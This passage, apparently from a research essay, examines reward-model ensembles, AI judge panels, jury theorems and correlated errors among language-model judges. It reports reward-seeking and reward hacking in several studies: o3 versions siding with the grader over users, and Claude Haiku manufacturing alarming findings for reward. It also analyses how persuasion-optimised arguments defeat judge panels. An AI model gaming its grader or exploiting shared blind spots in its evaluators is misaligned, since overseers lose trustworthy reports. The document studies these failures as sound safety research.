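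The two experiments seem to conflict on which rule for combining members' scores works best. Coste and colleagues found that the minimum and the variance penalty beat the mean when labels were noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules, with the mean usually at or near the top and the minimum generally worse. In their data, conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the Reddit task, where they suspect that disagreement among members was a bigger problem. The results are compatible if conservative rules help when members' individual errors are large, as is likely with small models and randomly flipped labels. When members share most of the remaining error, none of the rules corrects it, and the minimum also rejects good outputs that one member underrates.

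### Cheaper ensembles

A five-member ensemble needs five models to score every output, and a pretraining ensemble also needs five pretraining runs. Later work has mostly tried to reduce this computation by having the members share parameters, which also limits how much they can differ.

The ensemble design that uses the fewest resources gives one network several scoring layers, or heads. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared a three-headed reward model with a single reward model and an ensemble of three separate ones. The policy and the proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. With the single model, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual. The three-headed model largely avoided the fall and performed about as well as the ensemble of separate models. It also needed only one pass through the training data,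 while each model in that ensemble had three.

The algebra of such a model shows what the heads can contribute. The shared network turns an output x into a list of numbers f(x), its features, and head i multiplies them by its own weights wᵢ and adds up the results. The mean of three heads' scores is

(w₁·f(x) + w₂·f(x) + w₃·f(x))/3 = ((w₁ + w₂ + w₃)/3)·f(x),

which is the score from a single head with averaged weights. When the finished model scores an output, then, separate heads make a difference only under a rule that uses more than their average, such as the minimum or the variance penalty. Nor can any head respond to something that the shared features leave out. If f(x) is the same whether or not the third step of an argument follows from the second, all three heads will miss a gap between them.

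Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between shared and separate networks. It freezes the pretrained network and trains a small correction to some of its layers for each ensemble member. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a typical correction has about 65,000 parameters, or 0.4% of the layer's roughly 16.8 million. Because the corrections are inside the network, the members can compute different features. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model built by merging several specialised parts, cites an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles protected better against exploitation than ensembles of linear heads. One would expect this result if the members' freedom to differ matters more than their number.

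In 2024, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed using weight averaging to combine several reward models into one. The developer fine-tunes the models under different conditions and averages each parameter across them, so scoring an output takes no more compute than with an ordinary reward model. *PIRA* (2025), which describes another method for training reward models, credits weight averaging with smoother scores and more stable behaviour when outputs differ from the training data.

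When the original models have similar parameters, the averaged model's score is roughly the mean of their scores, so it brings some of the benefit of the mean but keeps any error the originals share. Because the averaged model gives only one score, the developer can no longer compute a minimum or see where the originals disagreed. Weight averaging also depends on similar members, because networks from different pretraining runs may store the same feature in different places, and averaging them parameter by parameter would mix unrelated quantities. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the work on both LoRA ensembles and weight averaging has considered only members that share a pretraining run, which was the weaker kind of ensemble in their own experiments.

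Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the minimum rule to the method in its title. In direct preference optimization, a policy π carries an implied score for every answer a to a prompt x:

β log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)).

Here π₀ is the original policy and β is a constant, so an answer scores highly if training has made it much more likely. The method trains several policies on different portions of the comparisons and gives each answer the lowest of their implied scores. Like ordinary reward models' scores, these lack a common zero, so the method adjusts each policy's scores to average zero for every prompt. It estimates the adjustment from comparisons that the policy did not train on.

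The members of this ensemble learn from different data, so their disagreement detects errors caused by too few comparisons more reliably. It is no better at detecting the raters' biases, because every portion of the data will contain them.

### Tests with AI judges in 2026

Later work mostly supports the findings of Eisenstein and colleagues. *PIRA* describes the robustness of ensembles as partial, and the most careful recent comparison, by Afrin and Shihab, found modest gains. They had a small language model with 360 million parameters write 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems. Five judges scored the answers, and the researchers tested all 31 combinations of one or more judges. They used some of the problems to tune the rules for combining scores and kept 120 for the final test. They used an exact check to determine whether each chosen answer was correct.

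For 44 of the 120 problems, at least one of the small model's answers was correct. The mean of all five judges' scores picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and the minimum and the variance penalty each did so for 13. The best single judge, which the researchers had identified beforehand on other problems, picked a correct answer for nine. About 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so choosing at random would have succeeded on about four problems. The panel did clearly better than chance, but it failed on most of the 44 problems where a correct answer was available.

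No rule for combining the judges' scores differed reliably from the mean, including one that gave less weight to judges with correlated errors. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), averaged over all possible choices of the single judge. The effect on inflated scores was stronger, with the chosen answer's overrating falling by 0.107 points (interval 0.080 to 0.139). The ensemble therefore gave a developer a more realistic estimate of the chosen answer's quality, but only slightly better answers.

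In a related test, averaging four judges reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent judges would. By the formula for the variance of a mean, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between two judges' errors. The true correlation may be lower, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors here against a single outside AI judge, which makes the judges appear to share more error than they do.

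These tests, like the 2023 experiments, used policies far weaker than current systems. Rosu and Wang (2026), in the Anthropic study *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, used a newer model but changed the form of the evaluation rather than the number of evaluators. They trained the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other AI models and report hidden behaviours. They first rewarded each investigation according to how concerning its findings were, then tried a yes-or-no reward on models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. Haiku exploited both rewards, learning to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

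Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and pick the better one, which made the reward harder to exploit. They also kept false alarms rare by using models with nothing to hide for half of the training. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for investigation quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

A persuasive but bad philosophical argument is similar to narrating a conclusion without establishing it, so asking a judge to compare two arguments might help with philosophy too. The cases with nothing to find would be harder to reproduce. Rosu and Wang could include them only because they knew which models had a planted behaviour, and nobody can supply training examples in the same way for the question of whether utilitarianism is true.

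### Policies that aim at the grader

In the ensemble experiments, a policy could learn to write lists or long summaries by trial and error, without any belief about what its reward models would score highly. A more capable policy might form such a belief and act on it. Two studies from 2026 examine when training produces this disposition, which researchers call reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking is hard to tell apart from ordinary helpfulness. If a model learns that its grader rewards one style of code and starts writing in that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tries to separate these two explanations. The researchers trained models on invented documents to teach them that the grader wants one thing and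 the users or developers want another, then observed whose wishes the models followed.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. More reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to what it predicted would score well, even when the people it served wanted something else.

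The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The later version showed no such shift. One course project on a different model can't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking, and that the model or the details of its training matter.

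Reward-seeking would change what an ensemble can achieve. A new reward model that penalises lists will correct a policy that has merely learned to write them, but a policy that works out what its evaluators reward would then try to satisfy the new model. If it knew that five judges would read its essay and that the lowest score would count, it could look for arguments that would convince all five. The ensemble experiments described here did not test policies that reason in this way.

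Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) examines why training makes a trait more common. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, expresses the pressures behind such changes as measurable quantities. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking, since every environment has a reward.

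Variety could have this effect because it reduces how often a narrow trick can earn a reward, without affecting a general habit of working out what the grader wants. Suppose a policy trains for 1,000 rounds, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in 100 rounds, while the general habit can earn one in all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick can earn a reward in only ten rounds, and the habit can still earn one in every round. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a deliberately simple mathematical model, reaches a similar conclusion. In that model, even a policy that very rarely reasons about reward at the start ends up doing so most of the time, provided the training is varied enough. The variety needed grows as a power of how rare such reasoning was initially.

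Both arguments concern varied environments rather than varied evaluators. A developer can vary the tasks a policy is given without varying the reward models that grade them, and vice versa. The prediction about reward-seeking applies when one reward model grades many kinds of task, so it isn't evidence that diverse panels make policies more manipulative.

Part of the reasoning may still apply to a varied panel of judges. A policy trained against such a panel gets little reward for a trick that works on only one judge, so training shifts it towards arguments that all the judges rate highly. Good arguments can meet that standard, so this shift may be what the developer wants. The outcome depends on whether it is easier for the policy to produce a good argument or one with a flaw that none of the judges can detect.

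## How many independent opinions does a panel of judges contain?

A developer who suspects that several similar reward models share their mistakes can instead take a vote from a panel of people or separately built AI judges. The usual argument for such panels goes back to an eighteenth-century theorem about majority decisions. The theorem assumes that voters err independently, but recent measurements show that AI judges' errors are far from independent.

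### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, that this probability is greater than one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

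The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. The majority of a few tosses can easily be wrong, but over many tosses the share of correct ones settles near p, which is more than half. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of nine 73%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) consider 100,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time. By the theorem, their majority would be wrong about once in eight billion decisions. No real electorate is that reliable, so they conclude that something must be wrong with the theorem's premises, mainly the assumption that voters are independent.

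Voters are statistically independent if, once we know the correct answer, learning how some of them voted doesn't improve our prediction of how the others will vote. Keeping the voters apart doesn't guarantee this. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, a government asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating. If they all rely on the same published figures, and those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will make the same wrong forecast. A theory they all accept can have the same effect, and so can weather that gives them all a headache.

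*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) separates the common causes of opinions, which affect several people, from private causes, such as how well one person slept. Only the common causes produce shared error. The verdicts of AI judges still have many common causes when no judge sees another's verdict, because developers train the judges on overlapping text with similar methods, and the judges all read the same argument.

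### Jurors who see the same evidence

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) worked out how shared evidence affects Condorcet's result. His premise that jurors vote independently would make sense if each juror had found a separate clue at the crime scene. But jurors in a courtroom all hear the same evidence, and it can mislead even a perfect reasoner, for instance if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the scene. Suppose we know that a defendant is guilty, and the first ten jurors vote to acquit. We would infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. If the votes were independent, the first ten would not change what we expect of the eleventh.

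Dietrich and List therefore assume that jurors are independent once we hold the evidence fixed. Let q be the probability that the evidence is not misleading, meaning that an ideal reader of it would reach the right verdict. Let M be the probability that a majority of the jurors agrees with the ideal reader. The majority is right either when the evidence is sound and the majority reads it well, or when the evidence is misleading and the majority misreads it. The chance of a correct verdict is therefore

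qM + (1 − q)(1 − M).

If each juror is more likely than not to agree with the ideal reader, then by Condorcet's theorem M, the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal reader, approaches 1 as the jury grows. The chance of a correct verdict then approaches q, the probability that the ideal reader is correct.

Suppose the evidence is sound with probability 0.8 and each juror agrees with the ideal reader with probability 0.7. A single juror is then right 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The table compares juries of this kind with juries of independent members who are also right 62% of the time.

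| Jurors | Majority right, independent jurors | Majority right, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 67% |
| 9 | 77% | 74% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

The two kinds of jury are hard to tell apart when they are small. If a developer tests panels of three judges and finds about the improvement that Condorcet's theorem predicts, they still know little about how a panel of 101 would perform.

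Shared evidence also limits what a unanimous vote can show. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely before the vote. If nine independent jurors with 62% accuracy all vote to convict, the probability of guilt is about 99%. If nine jurors with the same evidence do so, it is 80%, and even ten million of them could not raise it, so a court that convicts only when it is 95% sure could never convict anyone in this example. Dietrich and List also prove that in a very large jury with shared evidence, a 70% majority justifies the same confidence as a unanimous vote, because either result makes it practically certain how an ideal reader would interpret the evidence, and the votes contain no other information.

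### Arguments selected to convince

The probability of 0.8 applies to evidence that nobody chose for its effect on the jury. But a policy trained for approval tends to produce arguments that evaluators find convincing, and a developer who uses best-of-n picks the most convincing draft.

Suppose a panel has to decide whether a claim is true after reading one argument for it, and the claim is as likely to be true as false. An ideal reader would find a typical argument convincing 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If the panel finds the argument convincing, the claim is at most 80% likely to be true.

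Now let the policy write m drafts and submit the most convincing. If the claim is false and the drafts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them looks convincing is

1 − 0.8ᵐ,

which is 49% for three drafts and 99% for 20. If the claim is true, at least one of three drafts will look convincing more than 99% of the time. A convincing argument therefore makes the claim 67% likely when it is the best of three drafts, and only 50% likely when it is the best of 20. With 20 drafts, the panel approves nearly every claim, true or false, and its approval says almost nothing about which it was. Adding members to the panel changes none of these figures.

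The assumption that drafts succeed independently probably exaggerates the problem, because some false claims have a defect that no draft can hide. But the example also leaves out learning, and a policy in reinforcement learning gets better at convincing its evaluators each round. A panel that knows how many drafts there were can lower its confidence, but voting can't recover the missing information. The panel would need new evidence, such as a counterexample that one judge finds independently of the text.

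Dietrich and List's ideal reader goes wrong only when the evidence itself is misleading. Unlike misleading evidence in a courtroom, the flaw in a bad philosophical argument is often visible in the argument itself, so an ideal reader would notice it, though real readers might not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a more general theorem that covers this case by letting every voter's chance of being right vary with the circumstances. That chance might be 90% for a clear argument and 40% for one with a well-hidden flaw. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the share of cases in which individuals are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which they are equally likely to be either.

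On the remaining cases, larger panels do worse. If each judge independently has a 40% chance of spotting a flaw, a majority of nine spots it 27% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time, so a single judge would be better. Under the theorem, larger groups still do better overall if voters' competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. That condition plausibly holds for arguments that people write in good faith, but selecting for persuasiveness favours the arguments on which it fails.

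### Counting effective votes

Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, published a formula in 1965 that researchers now use to measure how much independent information a panel contains. If k judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their effective number of votes is

n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If each judge is right with probability p, the variance of the share of correct votes follows the formula for the error variance of an ensemble's mean score, with p(1 − p) in place of s², as in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026). Setting this equal to the variance for n_eff independent judges and solving for n_eff gives Kish's formula for the effective number of judges. This number equals the panel's size when the judges' errors are uncorrelated and falls to one when they always err together. For any fixed positive correlation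 ρ, n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges the panel has.

The effective number of votes measures how much the share of correct votes fluctuates, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on dividing up hard problems, explains that if shared causes sometimes lower the judges' accuracy but always leave it above one half, the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows, only more slowly. The majority's error rate stays above some minimum, however many judges are added, only if shared causes sometimes push the whole panel's accuracy below one half.

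Two panels whose judges' errors are equally correlated can differ in how accurate their majority votes are. In two imaginary panels, each judge is right 75% of the time and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.12, so neither panel can exceed about eight effective votes. The first panel's judges are right 60% of the time on half of the questions and 90% on the other half. The second panel's judges are right 40% of the time on about 16% of the questions and 81% on the rest. As the panels grow, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% in the first but only 84% in the second.

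### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effective size of a panel of nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main test used 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset. For each pair, a judge had to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

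The 36 pairs of judges had error correlations between 0.161 and 0.603, with a mean of 0.391. The effective number of votes was therefore

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18.

Any five of the judges supplied 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four added only 0.22. A panel of unlimited size with the same average correlation would supply 2.56.

Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses to a prompt. Kohli also simulated judges who had the same error patterns on questions of similar difficulty but made their errors independently, to measure how much the correlation weakened the panel.

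| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge was clearly more accurate than the panel on three of the four datasets, and about as accurate on MNLI. But identifying the best judge requires an answer key, and the best judge varied, with Qwen3-32B leading on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on others. For a developer without a key, the panel's average member might be a more useful comparison. On MNLI, the nine judges' average accuracy was 67.5%, so voting gained about 4.5 points over picking a judge at random.

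Unanimous votes were much less reliable than they would have been if the judges were independent. The nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous votes were still more reliable than split ones, on which the panel's error rate was 36.9%. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but did not agree on the same wrong label. The judges often erred toward "contradiction", which made up about half of the wrong labels on the items they all missed but was the correct label for only 16.5% of the dataset.

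Some of these errors are open to dispute. Of the 51 items that all nine judges missed, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half the annotators agreed on any one label. When Kohli kept only the items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of votes rose only to 2.67, so ambiguity explains a small part of the correlation.

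Kohli estimates that panels of ten people contain between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same three sentence datasets. Kohli drew the ten labels for each item at random from the 100 available, which treats the annotators as interchangeable. Kish's formula then gives an average correlation between two people's errors of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the AI judges. The estimate applies to strangers drawn at random from one crowd of annotators, and is weak evidence about people who share training or convictions. Part of the human advantage may also come from careless mistakes, which lower the correlation between two people's errors without adding insight.

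More sophisticated ways of combining the nine votes hardly helped. Kohli tried weighting each judge by its measured accuracy, and the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one on any of the four datasets. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. The method infers the truth largely from agreement, so it can treat a shared error as correct. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI.

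Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made the panel slightly worse. The judges' mean error correlation rose to 0.456, which left 1.94 effective votes, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. This is some evidence that reasoning can lead different models to the same mistake, which matters because judges will have to reason about long arguments to assess them.

### Does variety among models help?

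Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation in Kohli's panel. Two judges from the same family had an error correlation only 0.047 higher on average than two from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the closest at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

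Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They compared pairs of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When both models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models, but those tempting errors are the ones that matter for a panel that has to resist persuasion.

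Models agreed on errors more often when they came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate, even if their companies and architectures differed. On the smaller leaderboard, the rate of agreement was about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, and more than five points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore reduce errors but increase the proportion that the judges share.

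Kim and colleagues also show that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it shares them. It underrates more accurate models, because it gives no credit for correct answers to questions it got wrong. Similarly, an AI judge of philosophy could reject an argument because the argument improves on the judge's own view.

More recent judges show the same trade-off between accuracy and independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 items from a later version of RewardBench. Each judge was right between 91% and 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the panel was equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. Ten weaker judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had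 an error correlation of about 0.2 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

The figure for strong judges may be too high, because mistakes in the answer key look like shared errors. Suppose three judges make independent mistakes, 3% of the key is wrong, and each judge's measured accuracy is 92%. The measured correlation between any two judges' errors would be about 0.3, even though the true correlation is zero. As judges become more accurate, a larger share of their apparent errors could come from the key.

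Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak models provided a more useful kind of variety. The errors of a leading model and a small open-weight one had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3%, with only 1.41 effective votes, so a developer who chose panels by effective votes alone would have rejected the most accurate one.

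Choosing judges from different model families doesn't always make their errors less similar. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt did. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The helpful pairing in that study combined a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with one that was quick to do so. Knowing which companies made two judges is therefore no substitute for measuring how their errors differ.

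The size of a panel is also a poor guide to how many independent opinions it contains. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) ran 32 models on the same three kinds of sentence task that Kohli used. By Kish's formula, the panel contained between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli's panel of nine did.

Li and colleagues point out that the count depends on what the panel is for. Kish's formula, as Kohli applied it, treats every departure from the majority label as the same kind of error. A panel could instead be used to reproduce the division of human opinion, such as 60% of people choosing one label, 30% another and 10% a third. The 32-judge panel was equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people when measured by how closely its votes matched the division of human opinion, and to between 4.2 and 6.5 when measured by how many different directions its members'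 deviations took. For philosophical questions on which informed people disagree, this division may be a more sensible target than a single correct label, though matching it would not show which side is right.

They also searched for better panels of five and seven members. They started with the most accurate judges and replaced at most two with models ranked 15th or lower. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved accuracy, because the judges they removed were strong but largely repeated each other's votes. The search used human labels to identify the redundant judges.

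### Why earlier panels looked better

The case for AI panels owes much to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which found that a panel of three small judges (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) did better than one large judge, GPT-4. The paper compared their marking with human annotators' on three sets of factual questions, using a measure that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On the first set, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 scored 0.627. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much to run.

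Kohli reconciles the two findings by saying that Verga and colleagues compared the panel with its average member, while the Kohli study compared it with the best one. This is only part of the explanation, because the panel in Verga and colleagues' study also beat its best member, by small margins, on two of the three question sets and in a test on ranking chatbots.

The tasks probably explain more. Verga and colleagues' question-answering judges were given a correct answer and had to judge whether the response contained it. Mistakes on such a task are often quirks of one model. GPT-4 seems to have brought in too much outside knowledge, and an instruction not to overthink raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725. On one dataset, each model that served as a judge got its most inflated marks when it graded its own answers. Voting removes errors like these because the other judges don't share them.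 The sentence tasks had no reference answer, so the judges had to rely on their own reading, and many misread the same items in the same way.

Panels can therefore be worthwhile even with few effective votes. In *SynthAVE*, the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any one of them. Voting offers some protection against a single judge's odd preference when a developer has no answer key for identifying the best judge. It helps much less against an argument that exploits a weakness all the judges share. Assessing a philosophical argument also looks more like the sentence tasks than like checking a response against a known answer.

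### When every judge accepts the same mistake

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) directly studied the worst outcome for a panel, which they call false consensus: every judge accepts the same false claim. They took true statements from a fact-checking dataset, made them false by changing a number or a name, and asked three small open-weight models to accept or reject each statement from memory. The correlation between two judges' failures to notice a change was 0.402 for numbers and 0.368 for names.

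Zhou and Lin then kept only the changes that GPT-4o could detect, to exclude statements that were too obscure. All three judges accepted 15.9% of the statements with a changed number, about three times the rate that independent errors would produce. They accepted only 3.1% of the statements with a changed name, but this was 18 times the rate under independence. Judges can therefore be strongly dependent even if they are rarely all wrong together, because independent judges would almost never all be wrong about an easy case.

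A common safeguard is to accept the panel's verdict when the judges agree and to send the case to a person or a stronger check when they don't. Zhou and Lin point out that this can't catch false consensus, because no disagreement triggers the check. Larger models did not solve the problem. On 190 false scientific claims, a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21, compared with 10 for the panel of small models.

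Giving the small judges a trusted reference text helped. When they had a passage that settled the question, they never unanimously accepted a changed number or name, or any of the 190 scientific claims. Their individual errors on the scientific claims were still correlated, at 0.25 with short extracts and 0.11 with full abstracts.

One of Zhou and Lin's control tests suggests that reference texts would be less useful for philosophy. In that test, the false statements contradicted themselves, so a careful reader could reject them without looking anything up. A majority of the judges accepted about 1% of these statements when working from memory and 14% when given reference texts. The judges may have compared each statement with the text and paid less attention to whether it made sense on its own. Philosophical arguments often have internal flaws like these.

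### Effective votes without an answer key

None of these panels judged philosophy. Kohli's tasks were classification and choosing between two responses, and Kohli notes that correlations may differ when judges assess open-ended writing. Zhou and Lin's claims were single sentences. Judges might agree less on a long philosophical essay because it has more features to notice, or they might agree more because they have learned the same ideas about what good philosophy looks like.

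Kim and colleagues offer one hint from a task that calls for judgment, rating how well résumés fit job descriptions. They compared the ratings of 20 models with a person's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This is probably an overestimate, because mistakes in the human ratings also look like errors the models share.

Jury theorems also require a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, philosophers dispute whether moral questions have such answers, although the theorems could also work with standards that a society has already constructed. The requirement is easier to meet if the panel votes on a narrower question, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

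Even then, Kish's formula requires the correlation between the judges' errors, and nobody can identify those errors without knowing the right answers. A developer who doesn't have the answers can measure only how often judges agree, and agreement can't reveal a shared error, whether in votes or in reward models' scores.

A developer could get around this by adapting Zhou and Lin's method, inserting known flaws into sound arguments and recording which judges miss them. The estimate would cover only the kinds of flaw the developer thought to insert. A policy selected for the judges' approval may produce others, and an argument tuned to persuade one judge can also persuade judges it was never tested on.

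The average correlation might not rise when that happens. Hossain and colleagues simulated errors concentrated in a vulnerable subgroup of judges and found that the panel's average correlation could fall while its majority decisions became less reliable. A policy needs an argument that works on only five of nine judges to win a vote, and the other four can remain as independent as before.

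## Do different people fall for the same persuasion?

A developer who doubts that AI judges are independent can use human judges. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provided four to six effective votes, more than nine AI judges did, but the annotators were labelling short sentences that nobody had written to persuade them. A panel meant to resist persuasion would naturally include people with opposed views, such as utilitarians and their critics, or Democrats and Republicans. This helps only if people who disagree about a conclusion also respond differently to the arguments for it. Researchers have often tested this in politics, and found that people who disagree usually respond alike to the same arguments.

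### Persuasion in parallel

Many psychologists and political scientists expected people on opposite sides of an issue to respond to the same argument in opposite ways. According to the theory of motivated reasoning, people want to be right but also want to reach particular conclusions, and they interpret new evidence to fit those conclusions. The theory's most dramatic prediction is backlash, in which an argument against someone's view makes them hold it more strongly. Lord, Ross and Lepper reported such an effect in a well-known 1979 laboratory study. If backlash were common, a panel of people who disagree would be an excellent defence, because an argument that persuaded half of them would strengthen the other half's opposition.

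Alexander Coppock, a political scientist at Yale, argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) that people on both sides of an issue move in the direction of the information they receive, by small and similar amounts. They still disagree afterwards, because they started in different places. The strong form of this claim is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, which Coppock concedes is trivially easy to refute. The weak form is that backlash doesn't occur. Both forms apply only to what he calls persuasive information, meaning facts and arguments intended to move an attitude in a particular direction. He excludes group cues, which tell people which groups support a position.

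*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 television campaign ads on 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, a new national sample watched one or two current campaign ads, or a car-insurance ad for comparison. On average, a campaign ad moved opinion of the candidate it targeted by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, in the direction its makers intended. The average effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Democrats' and Republicans' responses to the ads differed by 0.035 points, with a standard error of the same size.

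In one partial exception, ads that favoured the Democratic side moved Democrats by 0.106 points, while ads that favoured the Republican side had no clear effect on them. Either kind moved Republicans by about 0.04 points. A formal test also rejected the hypothesis that every subgroup responded equally when rating candidates, though the effects were small in all of them.

A small average effect is also less reassuring when someone can choose which message to send. Coppock and colleagues estimated that the ads' true effects on candidate ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07 points. If those effects follow a bell curve, the best of 49 ads would move ratings by about 0.21 points, four times the average. The differences between ads in that study could have been due to chance, but Hewitt, Coppock and colleagues (2024) later found "small but meaningful variation" among 617 ads that campaigns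 had tested on more than 500,000 people.

Written arguments are closer to philosophy than television ads are, and they had larger effects. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, recruited 3,567 people from an online labour market and 2,169 policy professionals, including journalists, congressional staff, academics and bankers. Each participant read either one real opinion piece arguing for a libertarian position or nothing, then answered questions about several policies. The table shows how much each of the four pieces that both groups read changed opinion on its own topic, in standard deviations.

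| Topic of the op-ed | General public | Policy professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Funding of the Amtrak railway | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A flat income tax | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Health care for veterans | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| The benefits of Wall Street | 0.70 | 0.57 |

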